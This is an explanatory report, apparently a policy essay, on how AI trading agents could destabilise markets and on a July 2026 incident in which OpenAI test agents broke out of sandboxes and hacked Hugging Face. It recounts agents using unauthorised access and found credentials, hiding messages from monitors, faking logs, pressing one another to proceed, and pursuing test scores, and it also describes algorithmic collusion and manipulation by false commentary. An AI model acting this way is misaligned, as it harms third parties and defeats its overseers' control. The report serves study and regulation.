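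The remaining trades include sensible responses to the trend or to analysts' views, and good traders might well respond to those in similar ways, so the models were not necessarily wrong together. The statistical link with capability is also less certain than it looks, because the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models.

The researchers next simulated a market in one stock, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They mixed language models with traders who bought and sold at random. As the proportion of models rose, the price followed the true value more closely, so the models' similarity did no harm.

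Then the researchers gave every agent the same false commentary in each round. It said the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower one. With only AI agents in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. One Claude model traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

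The false commentary was an extreme test, since it was unanimous, never stopped and included instructions. Real investors would also have other sources of information. But the experiment shows that the same agents can steady or disrupt a market, depending on what they read.

### Algorithms that learn to collude

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied trading programs that use Q-learning, a method of trial and error, rather than language models. Each program keeps a table of the estimated profit from every possible trade in every market situation, and updates it after each trade. For example, if the estimate is $10, the trade makes $6, and new results have a weight of 10%, the estimate falls to $9.60. Full versions also count the trade's effect on later profits.

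Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put AI trading programs in a simulated market as speculators with good information about an asset's value. When such speculators compete hard, they quickly drive the price to that value, which leaves little profit for any of them. A cartel would trade less aggressively and earn more. The programs learned to do the same, in the paper's words, "without agreement, communication, or intent".

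*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two ways the programs came to collude. When there was little random trading, they learned that an aggressive trade moved the price past a certain point, after which the others also traded aggressively and everyone's profits fell. When there was a lot of random trading, aggressive trades sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the programs then rated those trades too low and stopped trying them. Goldstein calls this second process "artificial stupidity". Collusion disappeared at intermediate levels of random trading.

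A second study by the same researchers, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, gave the programs some ability to plan ahead and added positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. After good news, the programs bought together and pushed the price above its true value. The positive-feedback investors then bought too, and the programs sold to them at a profit. In slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) describes the result as a bubble followed by a "crash-like reversal".

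Goldstein argues that the results of such experiments should carry over well to real markets, because an algorithm cannot distinguish a laboratory from the real world. This is plausible for simple Q-learning but less so for language models, because some of them behave differently when tested, as Breeden pointed out. The simulated market also has only a few well-informed speculators, whereas in a real market a cartel that passed up profitable trades might attract competitors.

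### Project Logos

In Project Logos, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a simulated market in which language models manage investment portfolios. They will compare the models' choices with those of managers who follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make the models' decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way and had published no results when BIS last updated *Project Logos* (2026) on 4 June 2026. Breeden said later that month that the work could also explore safeguards.

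### Five failure modes and three rules

The experiments and the House letter suggest five ways AI agents might fail. The table compares them with the three main American safeguards: the market access rule, which makes brokers check orders before they reach an exchange; limit up-limit down (LULD), which keeps each stock's price inside a moving band; and the market-wide circuit breaker, which halts all trading after a 7% fall in the S&P 500.

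| Failure mode | Market access rule | LULD | Market-wide halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One runaway agent | Should contain it, if the broker sets sensible limits | Helps only if the agent moves a stock's price sharply | No effect |
| Many small accounts selling at once | Every order can pass | Interrupts a sudden fall but not a gradual one | No effect unless the selling spreads to most large stocks |
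| Tacit collusion without a price jump | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Shared false information | Does not check why a customer is trading | Gives people time to find the error after a sudden move | Does the same if the whole market falls far enough |
| Stress spreading to markets without halts | Does not cover most crypto or futures trading | Covers only shares and exchange-traded products | Stops shares, options and stock index futures, but not crypto |

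### One runaway agent

The rules are strongest against a single faulty agent, because Knight Capital's failure in 2012 was similar. An agent with $5,000 in a separate account cannot buy $50,000 of shares if the broker enforces the limit. Robinhood says it does not supervise agents, but this check still applies because the market access rule covers orders whether a person or a program chose them.

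The customer can still lose a lot through orders that are each within the limit. If an agent keeps buying and selling the same shares, and each round trip costs 0.1% of the account, a $5,000 account loses almost $2,000 after 500 round trips. The broker's check for repeated orders might stop this, but the rule lets the broker decide how many are too many.

An agent at a large trading firm could do far more damage. The firm-wide capital limit that Knight lacked would contain the loss whatever the agent's reasons for trading. But Citigroup's error in 2022 showed that a firm can have many controls and set them badly.

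### A hypothetical: 200,000 accounts sell one stock

Suppose a company in the S&P 500 trades at $50 a share, and 200,000 customers each hold 100 shares in accounts run by AI agents. The agents all read the same worrying report and place orders to sell all the shares at once. Each order is worth $5,000, and together they total 20 million shares, or $1 billion.

Every order can pass its broker's checks. The customers own the shares, so selling them creates no debt. An order for 100 shares is not suspiciously large, and the price is the current market price. The orders are not duplicates, because each comes from a different customer. The market access rule does not require a limit on how much of one stock a broker's customers may sell in total, and if they use several brokers, no broker sees the total.

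The safeguards listed in the House letter's fifth question would not help much. Limits on funding, positions and order sizes usually apply to one account at a time, and each of these accounts is behaving normally. Requiring customers to approve trades might work better if it slowed some of the trades down.

The outcome depends on how quickly the orders arrive. Suppose they all arrive within a minute, and the order book holds bids for 800,000 shares between $50 and the lower price band of $47.50. The first 8,000 customers use up those bids. The other 192,000 still want to sell, so the stock enters a limit state at $47.50. If no buyers appear within 15 seconds, LULD pauses trading for five minutes. So far nobody has lost more than $250 compared with the starting price.

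The exchange then has to find buyers for 19.2 million shares in a reopening auction. The pause gives investors time to read the report, and some will buy if they think it is wrong. But LULD does not guarantee the sellers a price. If too few buyers appear, the exchange extends the auction and allows a lower price, and agents that left market orders in place must accept the auction price.

The agents might instead spread their sales over the whole day. A common rule of thumb, which Kohli also uses, estimates the fall in price as the stock's normal daily volatility multiplied by the square root of the ratio of the amount sold to normal daily trading.

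| Normal daily trading in the stock | Normal daily volatility | Estimated fall from $1 billion of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2% | 0.6% |
| $1 billion | 3% | 3% |
| $250 million | 4% | 8% |

The last estimate is the least reliable, because Kohli does not apply the formula to sales larger than a normal day's trading. In all three cases, the price bands would probably follow the price down without triggering a pause. LULD would therefore pause trading in the sudden version of this failure but not in the gradual one, although the gradual one gives buyers more time.

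Neither case would trigger a market-wide halt, which requires the S&P 500 to fall 7%. If the company makes up 0.5% of the index and its shares fall 10%, the index falls by 0.05%.

The market access rule might even make the fall worse, because it could limit buying while letting all the sell orders through. Many retail brokers send their customers' orders to large trading firms, which often buy the shares themselves and sell them later. Those firms have capital limits under the same rule. If orders to sell $1 billion of shares arrived at once, the limits might stop the firms from buying, as some market makers said happened on 24 August 2015.

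### If agents sold the whole market

Kohli, an independent researcher, modelled a wider version of this failure, in which AI agents manage a share of all US stocks. One provider accounted for 80.5% of consumers' chatbot use in September 2026. Kohli calculated that, at this concentration, the outputs of any number of agents would be about as varied as the views of two independent investors. Even if customers were spread evenly over a huge number of providers, the equivalent number of independent investors would rise only to about 3.5, because different companies' models tend to produce similar outputs.

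The market-wide selling in the model came from automatic risk controls, not from the agents' similar views. Many of the agents had controls that cut a client's holdings when prices became volatile or losses reached a set level. Portfolio insurers sold for much the same reason in 1987. When agents with similar views change their assessment of a stock, they mostly move the money into another one. This crowds them into and out of particular stocks, as in the hypothetical above, but leaves the total invested much the same.

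When agents controlled 5% of the market, their trading lowered share prices by about 1.4% or more in the worst 1% of five-day periods. When they controlled 15%, the figure was about 2.2%. Kohli also replayed the early 2020 crash with agents holding 10% of the market, and they deepened a fall of about 40% by nearly nine percentage points.

These estimates depend heavily on assumptions. Kohli assumed that half the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises, but nobody knows whether real agents will. The model also runs in one-day steps, so it cannot show a crash that lasts minutes. A 5% share is far more than retail agents are likely to control today.

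The model is more useful for comparing remedies. Three remedies together reduced the worst selling by 63%: varying the levels at which agents sell, spreading their sales over time and limiting their combined trading. Using more AI providers made almost no difference. The three remedies resemble a cause-independent limit because they work whatever made the agents want to sell, but no current US rule requires them for retail agents.

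### Collusion without a price jump

None of the three safeguards would detect the kind of collusion that Dou, Goldstein and Ji found. Each order would be small enough to pass a broker's checks, and prices would move less sharply than they should. Goldstein told Fortune (2025) that the trading agents "basically converge to this pattern where they are not acting aggressively".

Collusion between trading agents would do little damage on each trade but could last for years. If it raised the cost of trading by one cent a share in a stock with 10 million shares traded a day, investors would lose $100,000 a day, or about $25 million a year. Halts and price bands were never meant to deal with collusion, so the law would have to deal with it.

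The law is poorly suited to catching collusion by these trading programs. Goldstein explains that regulators have traditionally looked for evidence that traders communicated or intended to collude, and the programs did neither. When they colluded through "artificial stupidity", they did not respond to one another, so there was no threat or punishment to find. Researchers also cannot easily check whether such collusion already happens, because market data do not show which traders use which algorithms.

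The bubbles in the other study do move prices. LULD might slow a fast enough reversal, but it would do little about a bubble that grew and burst over several days. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) suggests that regulators need statistics on how prices move from one period to the next, since an unusual pattern over time can reveal a problem even when each order looks harmless. Existing records could support tests based on these statistics, but the tests would detect a problem without stopping it.

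### Shared false information

A broker's checks compare an order with the customer's limits and the current price. They do not test whether the customer's reason for trading is true, and it is hard to see how they could. If a false report makes thousands of agents sell, their orders look the same as orders prompted by real news.

A pause gives people time to correct a false report, but agents may use that time badly. In June 2024, while trading in Berkshire Hathaway was paused over a false price, Interactive Brokers customers sent in market orders that drove the price far too high when trading resumed. Agents that trusted a false price could make the same mistake in much larger numbers. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, the false commentary continued in every round, so waiting would not have helped the agents.

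Smaller errors would not trigger any halt. Kohli gave agents a false, pessimistic view of shares for five days. The market fell by about 1% when this affected only the largest provider, with about 80% of the agents, and by 0.2% when it affected one of ten equal providers. Using more providers therefore helps if one company's model goes wrong, but it did not reduce the market-wide selling caused by risk controls. It also does not help if every model reads the same false report.

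### Stress in markets without halts

A stock-market halt does not stop an agent from trading other assets. Robinhood is adding crypto to the assets its agents can trade, and it had launched perpetual futures and round-the-clock share trading by October, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on its earnings call.

Suppose an agent manages $3,000 of shares and $2,000 of crypto, and has to raise $1,000 in cash after a loss. It would normally sell $600 of shares and $400 of crypto. If a market-wide halt has stopped share trading and the agent does not wait for it to end, it sells $1,000 of crypto instead. Across 200,000 such accounts, crypto sales would rise from $80 million to $200 million. Crypto exchanges would then close some borrowers' positions automatically, as they did in October 2025, which would add to the selling.

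During a 15-minute trading halt, an agent could sell crypto or just as easily wait for the halt to end, and its choice may depend on its instructions. People can also sell crypto during a halt, but few watch several markets at once and respond within seconds.

Market makers could spread the stress too. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* calculates a level of stress at which market makers withdraw, and finds that they do not return as soon as stress falls below that level. If this is right, a brief shock could leave a market that has no trading halts short of buyers for some time.

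In August, the economist Markus Brunnermeier proposed to central bankers keeping some markets separate, so that people could still run one part of the system if AI agents disrupted another (Brunnermeier 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*). Separation would limit how far a failure could spread, but prices in the separated markets could drift apart, as futures and share prices tended to do under the New York Stock Exchange's collar.

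### Do agents need rules of their own?

Breeden thinks the present rules may not be enough. The Bank of England's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", she said, and it is probably unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. She raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but as a question for research such as Project Logos rather than as a proposed rule.

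Brunnermeier warns that an AI agent may learn to predict people while its own reasons make no sense to them, whereas human traders can usually explain their reasons to one another even when they know different things. This would make it harder for a supervisor to tell a faulty agent from a well-informed one during a crash.

There are also good reasons to wait. Klement says agents are still a small part of the market, and the basic models in Hansen and Lee's experiment followed the crowd less than professionals did. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins warned that the SEC can smother innovation when it treats new things as inherently suspect.

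Some of the supposedly new failures are old. In 1990, the economist Bradford De Long and colleagues showed that well-informed speculators can make a market less stable by buying ahead of investors who chase rising prices, as *Conditional Estimates of Diffusion Processes for Evaluating the Positive Feedback Trading* (2021) explains. The planning programs of Dou, Goldstein and Ji found much the same strategy. Small investors also acted together without AI agents in 2021, when they bought shares in the video-game retailer GameStop.

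Price bands and halts apply regardless of cause, so a new kind of failure is less of a problem for them than for the law on collusion, which depends on what the traders said and intended. The case for new rules is therefore stronger for collusion than for sudden crashes. The market access rule already had a gap for crowds of small accounts before AI, but the gap mattered less when customers read different things and took different amounts of time to act.

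A kill switch for agents would have its own problems. It would remove buyers as well as sellers, including agents with accurate information, which made prices more accurate in the simulation by Ross and colleagues. It might also create a stronger magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt. In October 1997, trading models did not account for the circuit breakers because nobody had programmed them to. An AI agent can read about a shutdown rule and try to sell before it takes effect, without anyone reprogramming it.

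Regulators would also have to know which orders came from agents. Robinhood's separate accounts make this fairly easy for agents that use its official connection. But when it launched the service, the company mentioned that customers elsewhere were using workarounds to give agents access to their accounts. A switch that worked by account type would miss those agents.

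## Learning from incidents with AI agents outside financial markets

After the crash of May 2010, the SEC and the CFTC could demand records from the firms involved, and the SEC could impose the same new rule on every stock exchange. No American agency has comparable powers over the companies that build AI agents for general uses such as writing software or searching the web. An incident in July 2026 shows how much of the process for turning a failure into a rule exists without such an agency.

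The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) mentions "recent incidents" that illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and interacting groups of agents. The passage doesn't name the incidents. The best-documented incident that fits is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

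The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's account. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated computer without internet access, and was meant to work alone. OpenAI had left off some of its public products' safeguards to see what the models could do.

The trouble began two months earlier, during training, when an agent left a note on 12 May in a shared service for installing software, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents then began using the service as an unofficial message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled the next problem did not know how much the agents were communicating.

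On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents took the service down. OpenAI's security staff blocked a known weakness, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI then resumed testing. By 8 July, the repair's completion date in OpenAI's timeline, agents had set up a new board by a different method and were back on the internet. This cause-specific fix failed almost at once because the agents kept looking for other routes.

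Between 10 and 12 July, agents used login details they had found online to get into Hugging Face's systems and look for answers to their test. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. The company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, almost eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs. By then, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

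The agents' persistence came partly from the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but reasoned that the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

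Some of the behaviour arose only because the agents could communicate. One agent noted that nobody had authorised an attack on a real company and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission. Other agents read the board and refused to take part. Testing each agent alone would not have shown how easily one could override another's caution. Agents also affected later ones without sending messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test in which another model found security keys left over from earlier agent activity and used them to give itself administrator access.

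The failure was bounded. The agents took a limited amount of private data, and OpenAI says its customers were unaffected. But the intrusion was stopped by Hugging Face's defences, not by an automatic limit on the agents. As at Knight Capital, a useful control existed but was not applied where it was needed. OpenAI had programs that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

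### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor carried out the investigation reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

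An AI agent's written reasoning may give investigators evidence of why it acted, whereas order records from 2010 show only what a trading program did. Such reasoning can mislead, though, and Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs.

The outside investigators could study the agents' failure in detail, but they saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. Fortune reports that their study covered 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the warning signs in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and repaired the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, praised the report but told Mission Local that it left open what OpenAI knew and when.

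### What companies have to report

In December 2026, the main laws on reporting AI incidents in the European Union, California and New York impose these duties:

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force, with EU enforcement powers since August 2026 |
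| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority in the 24-hour case | In force since January 2026 |
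| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect in January 2027 |

High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, medical devices and critical infrastructure. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment to the Act had set the new dates as 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

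*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

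Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face break-in met all these conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every route they could find. The break-in also injured nobody, so it fell short of a catastrophe. An official at California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

Arnold and Llerena object that a company owes a report only after it has decided that a model was deceptive or that catastrophic risk has risen. They argue that the report should supply the facts for that decision. They would require reports of unexpected events, dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards even if nobody was hurt. Regulation SCI's quarterly reports of minor failures already work more like this.

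California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These assessments cover models that the public cannot use, like the main one in the July incident. But an assessment can miss a danger the company has not thought of, as Knight's annual reviews did.

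The EU's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Companies still have to judge how serious an incident is. OpenAI may not have been legally required to file its report on the July incident, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026).

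### Whether anyone must investigate

Neither California's law nor New York's requires anyone to investigate a reported incident or to write a rule afterwards. A California report needs to contain little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. The state's Office of Emergency Services must send summaries of what it learns to the governor and legislature. The law's incident section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets the office adopt regulations for the narrow purpose of recognising federal reporting rules that are at least as strict.

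Another part of the California law comes closer to a duty to learn. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, though the legislature can ignore its advice.

The EU's rule for high-risk systems goes furthest. The company must investigate the incident, assess the risk and correct the problem, and the national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. But the rule does not yet apply, and it leaves the first investigation to the company whose system failed. For general-purpose models, the AI Office may demand documents, test a model and order changes, but it is not required to do any of this after an incident.

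Regulators can respond to a failure without a legal duty to investigate it, and no law forced the SEC to write price bands after 2010. American aviation has a stronger arrangement, in which the National Transportation Safety Board must investigate civil aircraft accidents and the government must reply within 90 days when the board recommends a change. The board cannot write the rule itself, but its recommendations are public, so the government cannot quietly ignore them.

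### What changed after July

OpenAI made most of the changes, and they bind only OpenAI. It quarantined the main model involved and paused some of its training. It now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever the model uses tools during testing or reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. This rule covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, and to distrust instructions from other agents that lack authority.

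The most general change is that staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. They no longer have to understand a problem before stopping it, so the rule is close to a limit that applies whatever the cause. But it depends on the monitors raising an alert and on staff following the rule, and agents can do a lot in the 30 minutes before a pause is required.

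Anthropic and Meta later disclosed similar incidents, in which their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report that, by late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, and OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July. The number of episodes is a poor guide to how dangerous they were, but it does mean that companies have plenty of failures to learn from. No American rule requires them to share the lessons with one another.

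The EU has the strongest legal tools. Its AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and asked both companies for information on security, outside testing and monitoring (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; summarised in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that its duties for general-purpose models mostly concern models a company has put on the market, and the main model in the July incident was for internal use only.

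California's attorney general opened an investigation, and OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company had opposed the law. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of California's remaining tasks. It treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later rules.

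California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, before the July incident. It would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Eight members of Congress called the dangers hypothetical and urged the governor to veto the bill, which he did. An early version of SB 53 also required yearly outside audits, according to a 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final law does not. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the July incident. This history fits Coffee's view that reform needs a crisis to overcome opposition, although the July incident has so far produced requests and inquiries rather than a binding rule.

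A bipartisan group in Congress has drafted the Great American AI Act, which would make developers of leading models disclose risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. The single-stock pauses of 2010 took effect within five weeks because the exchanges already had a regulator and a mechanism to adapt. Five months after the Hugging Face break-in, AI developers in the United States have no such regulator or mechanism.

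### Halts designed before the failure

In December 2025, before the break-in, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed automatic halts for groups of AI agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), they imagine many specialised agents trading services in a controlled online market. Together the agents might do things that none could do alone, so checking them one by one would not be enough.

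The proposed circuit breakers would monitor volatility, rapid rises in transactions between agents, whether one group is taking an abnormal share of resources, and the speed at which agents create new tools. Related controls would watch for agents creating many other agents or suddenly doing much better on standard tests.

The response would depend on the severity of the problem:

- **Local slowdown:** the market charges certain agents more for each transaction or limits how often they can act.
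- **Quarantine:** it isolates agents that pass a capability threshold and restricts their computing power.
- **Emergency restriction:** it switches off especially risky functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves.
- **Full pause:** it stops all non-essential activity by agents.

After a halt, overseers would have to find out what had happened, and contain it if necessary, before the market fully resumed. This is stricter than a stock-market halt, which ends after a fixed time. The stricter rule gives investigators time to find the cause, but could keep harmless agents idle for days.

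Trained and certified people would have authority to intervene, and some automated systems might too, because people may react too slowly. Stopping an agent would also require finding every task it had passed to others. Tomašev and colleagues would tie each agent's identity to a legal owner and hide details of the monitoring from the agents. Secrecy might weaken any magnet effect, though secret thresholds made no difference to halts at the two European trading venues.

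The proposal gives no numbers for its thresholds, and the history of market halts suggests they will be hard to set. Suppose an operator stops all activity when traffic reaches 20 times its normal level, and normal traffic then doubles every three months. After a year, normal traffic is 16 times higher, so the original threshold is only 25% above it. The Dow's point thresholds went out of date in a similar way. If the threshold moves with recent traffic, a slow increase may never trigger it, just as price bands can follow a gradual fall. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose during a training run, and a moving threshold could miss that kind of change.

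A limit on traffic to the software service might have triggered before the outage on July 4. It is less clear that such a limit would have caught the new message board, because the agents hid their messages in folder names. A monitor that counts only approved transactions would have missed those messages.

A larger problem is who would run the halt. The design depends on a market operator that controls what goes in and out, as an exchange does, but the agents in July crossed three companies' systems. Only OpenAI could have halted its agents everywhere, and it did not know that the attack on Hugging Face was coming from its own tests. Hugging Face could only defend its own systems.

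### Whether there is a second try

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for learning from failures. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That leaves time to find faults while they are small. Like Wildavsky, they prefer building resilience to trying to predict every danger. They want governments to gather evidence on AI failures and strengthen defences that help against many threats. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a fault in one dominant system could then affect everyone.

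Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will suddenly escape control by pursuing a badly specified goal. They argue that a system that interpreted instructions so poorly would fail at ordinary tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected trial and error for dangers that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He wrote that the approach of "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience" cannot work for these dangers, because there would be no chance to learn from the error. People would have to foresee them and pay to prevent them without ever having seen one happen. The survival arithmetic for systems that a single fault can destroy leads to the same conclusion.

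Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that smaller failures might not help, because an AI system with harmful goals could behave well until people could no longer correct it, and only then pursue those goals. Engineers who had fixed every visible fault would see fewer accidents as their systems became more capable, and might wrongly conclude that greater intelligence made the systems safer.

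Narayanan and Kapoor must assume that the first serious failure will be survivable, that people will notice it, understand it and spread the remedy before something worse happens, and that later failures will be similar enough for the remedy to help. Bostrom must assume that some AI failure could be unrecoverable the first time it happens, and that earlier failures would not teach people enough to prevent it. He does not have to assume that disaster is likely.

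The Hugging Face break-in gives each side some support. It was a survivable warning that exposed faults OpenAI could repair. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public version of ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely in a similar test. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety depends heavily on the controls around a model. But slow adoption gave no protection, because the main model attacked another company before any customer had used it. OpenAI also missed or misread the first signs, and its first repair failed within days.

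Unlike Bostrom's patient deceiver, the agents wrote down their plans in reasoning that OpenAI could read, and risked discovery for a test score. This is evidence that models like these misbehave early and visibly. It is much weaker evidence about more capable systems, because a system waiting for a better opportunity would not yet have caused an incident to study.

Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that before July, some AI security experts had said only a real accident, a "Three Mile Island for AI", would make policymakers act. Waiting for such an accident relies on Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that the first serious failure is survivable, even if the people waiting share Bostrom's fears. Automatic limits set in advance rely less on that assumption, but they would still have to work against a system that might try to get around them.
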